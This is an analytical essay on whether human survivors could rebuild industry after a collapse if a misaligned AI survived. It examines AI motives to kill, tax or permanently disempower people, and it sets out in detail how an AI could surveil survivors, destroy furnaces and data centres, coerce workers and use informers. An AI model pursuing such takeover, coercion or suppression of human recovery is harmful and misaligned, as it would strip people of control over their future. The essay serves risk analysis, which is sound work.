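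An AI could also misjudge its own abilities. It might run a chip factory successfully in simulation, then discover after the collapse that nobody had recorded the settings of one essential machine. Or it might start a limited war that escalated. People might also bring down the grid to stop an AI. In all these cases the collapse would come before the AI was ready, so the timing argument is no reason to expect it to survive.

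The AI might still survive on a small scale. A few chips, some solar panels and two remotely operated robots could in principle be enough to start scavenging for more. The robots would have to keep repairing each other with salvaged parts, which no present-day robots could do for long. If they managed it, the AI and the human survivors would both be trying to rebuild from ruins. People would have the advantage that their bodies heal and they can reproduce without factories, while the AI would remember how everything used to work.

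### How close is self-sufficiency in 2026?

Cotra's demanding test for self-sufficiency is whether AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to repair power plants and buildings, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and make the wafers into chips. They would also have to find new materials as old sources ran out and protect their equipment from hazards such as geomagnetic storms.

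No major industry can yet run without people. In her newsletter *Planned Obsolescence*, Cotra uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines could just barely keep an industry going by themselves. Modern farms depend heavily on machines, but their output would fall to zero if nobody could do farm work. Cotra thinks AI research is close to adequacy and may have reached it. AI production, which includes chip factories and power plants, would reach it later because it requires robots that can do many kinds of physical work.

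Those robots are still scarce. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production was doubling every six months, but most of the robots could do little useful work, and buyers mainly wanted them for research or marketing. Existing suppliers make enough precision gearboxes for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, output could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

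Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain the current AI population. At 10 million robots a year, manufacturers could build 30 million in three years, but these could replace 30 million workers only if each robot could do a person's job and rarely broke down. The factories would also need people at first. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take 40,000 to 120,000 factory workers, assuming human engineers and managers are in charge.

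A new data centre can be running within a year, but the energy infrastructure to power it could take a decade, according to 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build*. An AI that wanted its own power supply would face the same delay unless it took over existing plants.

Forecasts of AI self-sufficiency differ widely. Cotra wrote in January 2026 that it might arrive within five years and was more likely than not within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* traces much of the disagreement to robots. Cotra thinks their main weakness is intelligence, which is improving quickly. Lee thinks their bodies, especially their hands, are also far behind, and that a robot whose elbow motor fails every week can't replace a worker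 whose body lasts for decades.

Lee and Cotra also disagree about unwritten knowledge. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this knowledge because automating the work would be profitable, and expects AI to get better at learning unfamiliar tasks by trial and error. This reply is stronger for chip factories, where automation could earn a lot of money, than for the thousands of ordinary suppliers they depend on.

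Cotra's test removes the people but leaves the machines intact, as a pandemic might. A nuclear war would destroy power plants and factories too, so an AI that could survive a pandemic might not survive a war. But the test also requires indefinite growth, whereas an AI trying to prevent recovery would only have to keep running and stay stronger than the survivors.

The AI could also make some survivors work for it. Cotra points out that a small number of coerced workers or willing defectors could be enough if the AI needed only hundreds or thousands of people. Lee agrees that an AI could direct workers through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything. But he thinks it would need tens of millions of workers, and he hopes they would refuse. If only 80 million people were left, 30 million workers would be more than a third of the population, and most survivors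 would have to grow food. An AI that caused a collapse on that scale in late 2026 would probably fail along with civilization or shrink to a remnant.

If part of the AI survived in one data centre powered by a nearby dam, it might need only a few hundred workers. It could offer them electricity, medical advice and protection from raiders, but they could cut its power for as long as it depended on them.

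## Would the AI have reason to stop people rebuilding?

An AI that kept running through the collapse could kill all the survivors, let them live but stop them from building a civilization that could rival it, or leave them free to rebuild. People could recover only in the last case. Most of the published debate is about whether a misaligned AI would kill everyone, so even a convincing argument that people would survive may be little evidence that they could recover.

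### The threat of a second AI

Survivors could endanger the AI most by building another AI. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues that people who had just produced one superintelligence could produce a second, which might be able to fight the first. Soares thinks killing people would probably be easier than monitoring them while they tried to evade it.

After a collapse, the risk that people would build another superintelligence would be a weaker reason to kill them immediately. Eighty million farmers couldn't build one until they had reliable electricity and then chip factories. The AI could leave villages alone for decades and act only when somebody restored the industries needed to make computers.

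AISafety.info also concedes, in *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?*, that an AI might not bother to target people in remote and harsh places, because they would pose no threat, "at least as long as they didn't start rebuilding human civilization". It was replying to participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest. One participant reported that the most common argument against extinction by AI was the difficulty of killing all but 5,000 people, the tournament's threshold for extinction. Forecasters pointed to the large populations in these places that could survive a nuclear or biological attack.

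That qualification matters much more for recovery than for the forecasters' estimates of extinction risk, because people who were safe as herders and fishermen might become targets once they reopened a steelworks.

How soon the AI acted would probably depend on how secure it was. An AI with thousands of armed machines could let people rebuild railways and hospitals and forbid only chip factories. A few people with explosives could destroy an AI confined to one data centre, so it might act against a nearby town that had a working lorry.

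Mutual fear could also lead to conflict. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe a situation in which people fear that an AI will gain the upper hand and the AI expects them to try to shut it down. Both might have an incentive to strike first, even if both would prefer to cooperate. They think people could stop an AI only before it became superintelligent, and a weakened AI in a ruined world might be similarly vulnerable.

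Suppose that lasting peace is worth 100 to the AI, striking first is worth 80 because it would lose some machines, and being attacked first is worth 20. The AI does better by keeping the peace only if it thinks the chance of an attack is below 25 percent. The survivors face a similar choice. If they armed themselves for defence, the AI might think an attack was more likely.

### Resources and waste heat

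People also use things that the AI could use. Soares points out that a wholly indifferent AI could take both the energy in the Sun and the energy in living things. Surrounding the Sun with solar collectors would by itself kill everyone, because the Earth would freeze.

That argument concerns an AI with an enormous industry. An AI that had just lost most of the world's factories would compete with survivors for resources it needed immediately. Scrap metal would be plentiful, but a working dam or a warehouse of spare chips might be worth fighting over.

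The AI could also make the Earth uninhabitable without trying to stop anyone from rebuilding. AISafety.info compares a superintelligence in control of the world to a technological civilization whose industry doubles much faster than ours. This growth might continue until the AI ran short of matter and energy in the solar system, whereas a nuclear explosion has a limited blast radius and antibodies can limit a pandemic.

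Waste heat alone would eventually make it impossible for people to live beside such an industry. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. If machines on the surface released as much heat as that, the average temperature would rise by roughly 50°C. An AI that started with a 10-megawatt data centre would reach that level after its energy use had doubled about 34 times. That would take 34 years if it doubled every year, or 340 years if each doubling took a decade.

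Most of the warming would come at the end. Seven doublings before then, the machines would have warmed the planet by less than 1°C. Survivors could therefore spend a generation or more rebuilding beside an AI that ignored them, and then lose their harvests within a few years. This might not happen if the AI moved its industry into space or didn't want to expand. But Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's notes on deaths from AI takeover, points out that if several AIs held power, one that wanted rapid growth could pursue it unless the others stopped it.

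### Estimates of how many would die

Greenblatt estimates about a 25 percent chance of extinction after a takeover, from three causes. Industrial expansion accounts for about 15 percentage points. Killing people to gain or keep power adds roughly 5, and an active wish to kill people, or to change them beyond recognition, adds about 4.

The estimate for industrial expansion depends on whether the AI would accept a short delay to keep people alive. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85 percent chance that it would have at least a slight motive to do so, but about a 20 percent chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough. An impatient AI might refuse to wait even a month, and AIs racing one another to expand might feel they couldn't wait. An AI with only a slight motive might also never get round to acting on it.

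One detailed reply to the notes puts the expected death toll much higher, at about 89 percent of people if a takeover happens. Its author expects a takeover to kill either relatively few people or nearly everyone, because people who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight back and either defeat the AI early or be exterminated. Hospitals, armies and power grids can hold deaths down for a while, but deaths can rise suddenly when those systems fail. The author compares this to plane crashes, where about half of fatal airliner accidents kill everyone on board and only a few kill around half.

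The comparison is weak because passengers share one aircraft, whereas people live in thousands of separate places, which is one reason RAND found extinction so hard to bring about. The argument about resistance is also weaker in a ruined world than in an industrial one, because eighty million farmers could do little to a distant AI, so it would have less reason to exterminate them. If the reply is right, though, few takeovers would leave a large population living among ruins, and the question of rebuilding would rarely arise.

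The author also doubts that a rogue AI would weigh pros and cons carefully. When present-day models defy people, it is usually because they have lapsed into a confused or malicious persona. An AI like that might attack survivors who posed no danger to it, or overlook some who did.

### The price of sparing people

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied to Soares that a takeover had about a 50 percent chance of killing billions of people, not 99 percent. He guessed that killing everyone would increase the AI's resources by only about one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. With so little to gain, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would matter more. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

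However, an AI wouldn't have a reason to spare people just because doing so would take few of its resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, calculates that a superintelligence that left a gap in a shell of solar collectors to let sunlight reach the Earth would lose about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the energy it could collect. The same share of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion would be about $77, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who asks.

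The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether the AI would care about people at all. Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it completely. Christiano expects an AI's preferences to form messily, and he knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that an AI wouldn't care at all about the civilization that made it.

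Soares accepts that an AI might well care slightly about something like humans, but expects it to replace humans with an improved imitation. Similarly, people who decided to preserve nature might redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffered.

The two were also partly answering different questions. Soares was explaining why a completely indifferent AI would kill people, whereas Christiano thought other causes of death were more likely. AIs at war with each other might seize resources in a hurry, and a weak AI might kill people because it had no other way to be sure of winning. An AI might also have some unusual preference, such as wanting to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre. War and weakness would be more likely after a collapse than in an intact world under one secure AI, so it is less reassuring there that sparing people would take few resources.

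### Would people be worth more alive?

An AI that cared nothing for people might still want what they produce. The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, models an AI too strong for anyone to punish or escape. It can steal everything people make or take part of it as a tax. If it steals, it gains *S* at first, but people then produce less and it gains only *s* in each later period. If it taxes them, it gains *T* every period. Let δ be the value it places on a gain in the next period, compared with the same gain now. The AI does at least as well by taxing if:

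δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

With *S* = 100, *s* = 10 and *T* = 30, the AI should tax people if δ is at least about 0.78. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. Such an AI would rule as a self-interested autocrat. Even if it enslaved people, it might give them healthcare and education to raise their output.

Survivors under this kind of ruler might rebuild their steelworks. The AI would have a reason to help them, because more industry would mean more tax, but they would remain its subjects. In Thompson's model, though, people can never overthrow the AI or build a rival to it, which is the danger that worries Soares. An AI that took that danger into account might encourage farms and mines but still forbid chip factories.

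The AI might also stop needing people's work. Soares notes that the number of horses fell sharply after the car was invented, and that many of the rest are alive because people like having them around. Thompson answers that people could still do work that wasn't worth the AI's time, even if the AI could do it better. If the AI needed nothing from people, it would have little reason to steal from them, although its industry might still harm them. Thompson suggests that people could pay it to do less damage, but survivors of a collapse would have very little to offer.

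The AI would have the most reason to trade with people while it still depended on them, for example to maintain its dam and salvage spare parts. Once robots could do those jobs, people would lose most of their bargaining power.

### Would a kind AI give back control?

If an AI did care about people, they might live well but never recover. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a likely future in which AIs care at least slightly about human welfare, so people survive with whatever quality of life fairly modest resources allow, but remain permanently disempowered. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) lists several possible arrangements, including the AI as a benevolent dictator or as a zookeeper who keeps some people alive. It adds that keeping people happy or well would probably require almost nothing of a sufficiently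 advanced AI.

Greenblatt thinks an AI with an extremely small motive to keep people alive might still boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while the survivors lived in a shelter.

An AI could risk far more by letting people recover than it would give up by keeping them alive, because a free civilization could turn against it. Greenblatt estimates that delaying expansion to spare people would probably lose the AI well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. If a free civilization had even a one in a million chance of taking everything from the AI, the expected loss would be more than a thousand times greater. An AI that cared just enough about people to spare them all could therefore still stop them from rebuilding.

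An AI that cared a great deal about people might also stop them from rebuilding. A rebuilt civilization could fight a nuclear war or release another engineered virus, so an AI devoted to people's safety might keep them away from dangerous technology forever. To let them rebuild, it would have to value their freedom as well as their welfare. One commenter on Soares's post suggested that AIs trained on human culture might come to respect the boundaries of beings that already exist, and so leave people alone. But the commenter also acknowledged that people might get only a tiny corner of existence with no prospect of growth.

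Carl Shulman thought the AI wouldn't need to keep people poor or technologically backward, and argued that it could easily provide several superintelligent police for every person. Soares thought it unlikely that people would end up alive but "shackled forever to a low tech level", mainly because he expected them to be dead. If Shulman is right, people might have advanced medicine and fast spacecraft but be unable to do anything the police opposed.

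A society in which the police never intervened is harder to classify. Bales notes that power over people doesn't always disempower them, and gives the example of a basketball coach who directs a team with its consent and for its benefit. If people had agreed to let an AI prevent nuclear war, and could withdraw their consent, they might still be directing their own future. Bales also mentions that a group of AIs could create institutions to limit their own power over people. But if the AIs could abolish those limits whenever they liked, people would be free only as long as the AIs allowed it.

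### Narrow and short-lived goals

An AI has the strongest reasons to stop people rebuilding if it wants as much as possible for as long as possible, but some misaligned AIs might want much less. An AI that caused a collapse while trying to win a war might have nothing left to do once the war was over. One that cared only about running a particular laboratory might defend the laboratory and its power supply but ignore a town on another continent.

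But an AI might pursue even a narrow goal without limit. If it wanted to make the laboratory as safe as possible, it might have reason to destroy every distant workshop, because each one destroyed would make the laboratory slightly safer. It would be less dangerous if it were satisfied with reasonable security. Some people expect AIs not to be so easily satisfied because, as Bales explains, more money or power usually helps an agent achieve its goals more fully.

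An AI could also have the narrow goal of suppressing recovery, even if it didn't fear the survivors or have its own plans for the Earth. For example, a military AI ordered to destroy an enemy's industry might keep bombing power stations long after both governments had disappeared. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

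An AI that cares mainly about the near future could be more dangerous at first and less dangerous later. Thompson warns that such an AI has more reason to take everything at once. Greenblatt similarly thinks an impatient AI might not wait for people to reach safety, though it would also be less interested in taking over and more interested in making deals.

People who survived that early danger might have a long time to rebuild. Suppose the AI valued each year 5 percent less than the year before. It would give a threat ten years away about 60 percent of the weight of an immediate one, but a threat 200 years away only about 1/29,000, so it would have little reason to use resources to prevent the more distant threat. Such an AI might ignore the first generators and steelworks and intervene only when people were about a decade from building a rival.

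## How could an AI stop people rebuilding?

An AI trying to prevent recovery would only have to notice when somebody began to restore large energy supplies, heavy industry, advanced computing or modern weapons, and stop them before they finished. It could ignore farming and most other everyday activity.

### The steps back to industry

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) asks how a state could stop anyone preparing an act of mass destruction. The answer depends on how long the preparations take, how easy they are to observe, and whether the police can distinguish them from activities they want to allow.

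Rebuilding industry is slow and hard to hide. A blast furnace runs hot for months in one place, and satellites can already detect steelworks by their heat. An American charcoal furnace of the early nineteenth century burned about an acre of woodland a day. A large dam takes years to build and floods a valley. Nearly 260 years passed between the first practical steam engine, in 1712, and the first commercial microprocessor, in 1971. Survivors with textbooks could go faster, but they would probably still need decades.

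A furnace's purpose is harder to identify, because the same steel can make ploughs or guns. A government has to distinguish between these uses, because closing every steelworks would ruin its own economy. An AI with no use for the survivors' prosperity could destroy every furnace above a certain size.

| What survivors would need | What would reveal it | How they might avoid notice |
|---|---|---|
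| Large power supplies | Dams, power lines, smoke and heat | Many small turbines and water wheels |
| Iron and steel | Furnace heat and felled forest | Melting scrap in small batches |
| Acids, fertilizer and explosives | Fumes and regular deliveries of raw materials | Village-scale production |
| Advanced computing | Chip factories and their steady power demand | Salvaged chips |
| Heavy weapons | Test firings, vehicles and depots | Rifles and homemade bombs |

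The methods in the last column would let people live better, but most of them would not produce enough to challenge a strong AI. Salvaged chips are the exception, because a group with a few hundred working processors, a stored copy of an AI model and a small dam might not need a chip factory. An AI worried about rivals would therefore want to seize or wreck the old data centres early. Most of them are in the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone there. Any chips the AI missed would deteriorate over the following decades.

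After that, people would have to make new chips. In an online discussion titled *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, one reader doubted that preventing dangerous technology would take a global police state, because computer manufacturing already passes through a few bottlenecks. An AI could also use those bottlenecks to stop people from making chips.

This strategy fails if people find a way to do the same thing on a smaller scale. Bostrom gives the example of enriching uranium, which is difficult partly because it takes a lot of energy and a large plant. A method that needed less energy or a smaller plant would make nuclear weapons harder to control. Restricting materials also doesn't work when the ingredients are already everywhere. Survivors watched by an AI would have strong reason to look for methods that work on a small scale.

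Rebuilding would be slow, so the AI would have many chances to notice it. Suppose a group needs 50 years to get from its first furnace to computers, and the AI has a 5 percent chance of noticing and stopping it in any given year. The group would have about an 8 percent chance (0.95⁵⁰) of finishing. But if 30 groups tried independently, the chance that at least one finished would be about 91 percent. If the AI's yearly chance were 20 percent, each group would have about a 1 in 70,000 chance of finishing, and the chance that at least one of the 30 finished would be about 1 in 2,300. An AI that stopped most attempts could therefore still fail to prevent recovery, but one with moderately good sensors could stop nearly all of them if rebuilding took long enough.

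### What uncontested dominance would allow

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives the most detailed argument that an AI could suppress everyone else. It examines whether an institution run by AI systems could keep power for millions of years. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Section 8 concludes that neither people nor other AIs could overthrow such an institution.

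They assume that the institution starts with uncontested military and economic dominance, can make any number of AI systems that stay loyal to it, and tries to keep its power for as long as possible. The loyal systems would do all the essential work, including producing energy, running the administration and commanding the military. People could then do the institution no serious harm by going on strike and would have to attack it instead.

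The institution would also have enough loyal systems to watch for attacks. Finnveden and colleagues mention that it could in principle replace the whole population with loyal systems, but they think stability would require far less. It could instead assign an AI to watch each person constantly. Some plots might still escape notice, but a serious attempt to bring down the institution would probably take many steps, each with a risk of discovery. A disloyal AI would be harder to watch if it was more capable than its watcher, so the institution might have to ban any AI more capable than its own.

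The paper then considers how much less control would be enough, which it describes as a more speculative question. It identifies three things the institution might need to control.

Military force is the most obvious way an AI could stop people rebuilding. Rebels could try to build defences strong enough to hold off the institution, but it would probably notice such a large project even with little surveillance. They could also try to destroy the institution, but it could keep copies of everything important all over the world, and they would have to destroy every copy. The researchers are most uncertain about hacking, because a single attack might spread through a highly centralized world.

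Recent progress makes that exception more important. In a controlled test reported by Bogaart and colleagues, an AI model that anyone can download broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security fixes that hadn't yet reached users. Survivors with a salvaged server and a model like this might find a weakness in the AI's drones or radio links. But they would first need a way to connect to those systems, and the AI would probably be much better at security than Firefox's developers.

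The institution might also have to stop people from escaping its reach. For Finnveden and colleagues, this means stopping colonists from leaving for unclaimed parts of space, where they could build a rival civilization. Survivors of a collapse are unlikely to build a spaceship without the AI noticing, but if its drones covered only one region, people could walk out of its reach.

Controlling ideas is the least likely of the three to be necessary. Human dictators censor people because they depend on supporters who might change their minds. An AI with reliably loyal systems wouldn't have that problem, so it could let survivors read and say whatever they liked. The researchers allow two exceptions: some arguments might make the AI's own systems disloyal, or it might see knowledge of a particular technology, such as a better kind of AI, as a threat. Burning textbooks would slow survivors down,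 but taking the machines would probably work better because, as Bostrom points out, people can rediscover information.

### The cost of watching everyone

Finnveden and colleagues estimated the cost of a watcher from the price of computing. In 2022 Amazon charged about $10 an hour to rent eight A100s, a type of AI processor. Together these probably did at least as many calculations per second as a human brain, though estimates for the brain are very uncertain. At that price, watching one person for a year would cost:

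$10 × 24 × 365 = $87,600

Computing hasn't become cheaper to rent since then. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists the same eight processors at $11.80 an hour in summer 2026. Ekrem Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median price across many providers of $1.94 an hour per processor in November 2026, or about $15.50 for eight. Newer chips do more work per dollar, but a watcher running on them would still cost roughly $10 an hour.

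A cheaper method is to check camera images at intervals. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* estimated in March 2026 that an AI could examine one frame every ten seconds from each of America's 100 million security cameras for about $30 billion a year, or about $300 a camera.

| People alive | One watcher each, 2022 price | One watcher each, November 2026 median | One camera each, checked every ten seconds |
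|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | $700 trillion | $1,090 trillion | $2.4 trillion |
| 78 million | $6.8 trillion | $10.6 trillion | $23 billion |
| 800,000 | $70 billion | $109 billion | $240 million |

These figures are only illustrative. At the 2022 price, watching everyone alive today would cost about six times the world's annual economic output, while watching 800,000 people would cost less than some technology companies spend on data centres. A collapse would therefore make surveillance much easier by leaving fewer people to watch.

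But after a collapse the AI couldn't rent processors from Amazon, so the number of working chips would matter more than their price. An H100 is about three times as fast as the older A100, so one watcher would need about two and a half H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's AI chips are equivalent to around 20 million H100s. If all of them survived, they could run about 8 million watchers, one for every thousand people alive today or one for every ten of 78 million survivors. Loyal AIs that need this much computing power therefore couldn't yet outnumber people.

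It could become true within a decade if industry keeps growing. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If the total stock grew at that rate, it would be a thousand times larger in seven or eight years. A collapse would stop that growth unless the AI could run the chip factories itself.

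Electricity would limit it too. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the chips it tracks would draw more than 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average consumption. On similar figures, 800,000 watchers would need a little over a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Watching 78 million people would take roughly 130 gigawatts. An AI powering 1,000 chips from a dam could run about 400 watchers.

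Even 400 might be enough if the AI used them well. Most people sleep for a third of the day and farm for much of the rest, and an AI could check a whole village by looking at its roofs, fields and chimneys once a week. For a population of 78 million, one watcher per thousand people would need only about 130 megawatts. Bostrom describes a similar saving in an imagined system where everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software examines the recordings and passes only suspicious ones to an officer, who can send a drone. He calculates that if this cost about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 percent of world output.

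### What a damaged AI could see

Many parts of such a system already exist. China has more than 600 million surveillance cameras, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026). When a man on a debtors' blacklist visited Beijing, the city's system recognized his face at a crossing and put his name on an electronic billboard. Schneier on Security's *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (2026) notes that people can now ask AI ordinary questions about video footage and get answers. A shortage of people to watch the screens used to limit mass surveillance, but AI is removing that limit.

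But nearly all of these cameras depend on the power grid and working networks, so they would fail in a collapse. They also cover the cities that survivors would be leaving. An AI could use satellites instead, but many small satellites in low orbit last only about five years, and it would need rockets to replace them.

Drones would be easier to replace, and the AI might not need many. A drone that flew at 100 kilometres an hour for ten hours a day and could see a strip 10 kilometres wide would cover 10,000 square kilometres a day. About 450 of them could look at all the land outside Antarctica once a month. Cloud, forest and roofs would hide a good deal, but smoke and cleared woodland would be easy to see.

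An AI would struggle to reach distant places. A drone that could travel 500 kilometres and return would let an AI with one base watch about 785,000 square kilometres, an area the size of Turkey but less than 1 percent of the world's land. To cover the rest, it would need well over a hundred bases, each with power, spare parts and something to make repairs. An AI confined to a dam in Canada could therefore dominate the surrounding region while people in New Zealand reopened a steelworks.

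It would also have to act on what it saw. Destroying a distant furnace takes a missile, an armed drone or somebody on the ground, and the survivors could rebuild a small one in a month. An AI with few machines might do better to hire people. It could give a town antibiotics and electricity in exchange for reports about its neighbours, or arm one group to attack another. Informers can also see inside barns, but they can lie, and the AI would be strengthening people who might later turn against it.

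A damaged AI might still need human workers or have only one data centre, so it would not satisfy the assumptions in *AGI and Lock-in*. It might be far stronger than anybody nearby, but its control would depend on growing faster than the survivors. If it built 50 new bases while the survivors relearned how to make steel, it could come close to the dominance that Finnveden and colleagues assume.

### Dominant powers that tried

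Several governments have tried to keep a weaker population from becoming dangerous again, though none has tried to stop people worldwide from rebuilding industry.

Iraq is the closest case, because its opponents wanted to prevent one industrial capability, not to govern the country. In 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed a nuclear reactor near Baghdad. Iraq responded by starting a secret programme to enrich uranium, partly with a method from the 1940s that foreign intelligence agencies weren't expecting. Inspectors discovered how large the programme was only after Iraq had lost the 1991 Gulf War. Lasting pressure and access to Iraq's factories worked better than the single air strike. For twelve years after the war, sanctions, air power and several years of inspections on the ground kept Iraq from restarting the programme, as American investigators confirmed after the 2003 invasion.

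Germany after the First World War shows how suppression can fail even when the winners know what to look for. The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks and military aircraft. Allied inspectors worked in Germany until 1927, but the army tested tanks and trained pilots in the Soviet Union. In 1935 Hitler announced that Germany was rearming, and the winners did not use force to stop him, though they had been strong enough to do so for most of the period since the war.

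Scattered people are hard to catch, even on an island, but an AI that couldn't find them might be able to lure them out with false promises. In 1830 the British colonial government in Tasmania sent more than 2,000 soldiers, convicts and settlers across the settled districts in a long line to drive out the Aboriginal people who were resisting colonization. In about seven weeks they captured two people and killed two. Over the next few years, a government agent persuaded nearly all of the roughly 200 who remained to leave, with promises the government didn't keep. Most of them died in exile.

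Control of the air isn't enough to stop people rebuilding. The United States and its allies drove the Taliban from power in Afghanistan in 2001 and flew over the country almost unopposed for twenty years. The Taliban recovered, with the help of safe areas in Pakistan, and retook Kabul in 2021.

Survivors of an AI takeover would lack some of the advantages that helped Germany and the Taliban. The Soviet Union lent Germany an airfield and Pakistan sheltered the Taliban, but survivors would have no outside country to help them unless the AI's reach was limited. The AI would have no voters who were tired of the war, and it wouldn't need soldiers, who sometimes refuse orders. The Dwarkesh Podcast gives the example of the East German border guards who would not shoot people crossing to the West in 1989, and warns that AI enforcers might be completely obedient.

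Other differences favour the survivors. Britain, the United States and the Allies of 1919 all had working economies and could replace anything they lost. A damaged AI might have to choose between repairing a drone and repairing its own cooling system. The history is therefore most worrying for people who face an AI with its industry intact, because many of the failures came from limits that such an AI wouldn't have.

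### When both sides learn

Droughts and soot don't adapt to what people do, so survivors of an ordinary disaster can get better at rebuilding with practice. Suppose the first attempt to restore industry has a 5 percent chance of success, and people learn enough from each failure to raise the next attempt's chance by one percentage point. They would then have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding within ten attempts, compared with 40 percent if they learned nothing.

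An AI would learn from the survivors' attempts to rebuild, just as they would. Finnveden and colleagues expect that the institution they describe could change its methods whenever it noticed a mistake, making another less likely. If the survivors' chance of success started at 5 percent and halved after each attempt, their chance of ever succeeding would be only about 10 percent, even if they tried forever.

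The result depends on how quickly the AI improves compared with the survivors. If the chance of success fell more slowly, to half of 5 percent on the second attempt, a third of 5 percent on the third and so on, survivors would have about a 23 percent chance of succeeding within a hundred attempts. Their chance would keep rising towards certainty if they could keep trying. An AI that improved too slowly would therefore delay recovery without preventing it.

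The AI would probably learn from experience more effectively than people could. It could send a lesson from one drone to all the others within seconds and remember it for centuries. People who tried to rebuild and failed might be dead, and those who survived couldn't warn other settlements by radio without the AI overhearing them. The survivors might never find out which mistake had given them away.

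The AI could learn only from the attempts it discovered. If it kept destroying workshops with tall chimneys, only those without them would remain, and it might wrongly conclude that people had given up. Iraq's enrichment programme similarly grew undetected after the attack on its reactor. The AI could search at random to find what it was missing, but this would use machines that it might need elsewhere.

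Hiding would also slow the survivors down. A forge that burns only at night, under a roof that spreads the smoke, can make knives and ploughs but not enough steel for a railway. Settlements that avoid trading with one another are harder to discover, but each must make everything for itself. Even if the AI never found them, the settlements might still be too small to rebuild an industrial civilization.

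## Could refuges or backups outlast a hostile AI?

Refuges and backups prepared before a collapse could improve people's chances of recovery. A refuge might keep a well-equipped group alive and organized, and a backup might preserve seeds or knowledge that other survivors had lost. But most of their designers were planning for wars, asteroids and pandemics, which don't search for survivors as a hostile AI might.

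### Refuges underground, at sea and on islands

In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007), the economist Robin Hanson proposed secret rooms deep in a mine, with supplies, a way to watch the surface and a way to keep intruders out. Hanson assumed that about 100 people could be enough to save the species. So few people couldn't run an industrial society, and perhaps not even a farming one, so Hanson suggested filling the refuge with practising hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers. Their descendants would have to repeat much of human history, but they could regain today's population and productivity within 20,000 years.

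The philosopher Karim Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks*, wanted underground refuges to be occupied at all times, because anyone who entered after a pandemic began might bring a slow infection with them. The idea comes from safety engineering. A lifeboat is useful whatever sank the ship, and a refuge might likewise save people from a disaster that nobody had foreseen. But a hostile AI that caused the disaster on purpose could also attack the refuges.

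In *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) set a stricter standard by requiring complete isolation from the Earth's surface. A refuge could be underground, underwater or in space, but it would have to store or make food and get rid of waste heat. They also recommend keeping the refuge secret, to protect the people inside from other survivors, and having some way to monitor the outside world.

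Nuclear submarines already come close to this standard, and navies design them to hide. Turchin and Green, in *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe*, suggest converting an American Ohio-class submarine, which has a crew of 155. If supplies replaced its 24 missiles, which weigh 59 tonnes each, and each person used 5 kilograms a day, the supplies would last:

24 × 59,000 / (155 × 5) ≈ 1,827 days

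That is five years, which is also about as long as a submarine can go without an overhaul in port.

People could hold out for much longer on an island. Turchin and Green, in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, look for places that can feed 100 to 1,000 people. They favour Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean, 3,000 kilometres from Réunion. It has no airport, about 45 people live at its research station, and the main island has 3,000 sheep. But it has no large trees, so people who lost their ships might never be able to build new ones and leave.

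Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, public health researchers in New Zealand, ranked island nations in 2020 by how well each could survive an extreme pandemic and help rebuild a technological society. Australia came first, followed by New Zealand and Iceland. Turchin and Green think New Zealand might be able to maintain mid-twentieth-century technology by itself, though without an advanced computer industry.

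| Refuge | People | How long they could stay isolated | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converted submarine | 100–300 | 6 months | about $1 billion |
| New submarine | 200–500 | 2 years or more | $2 billion |
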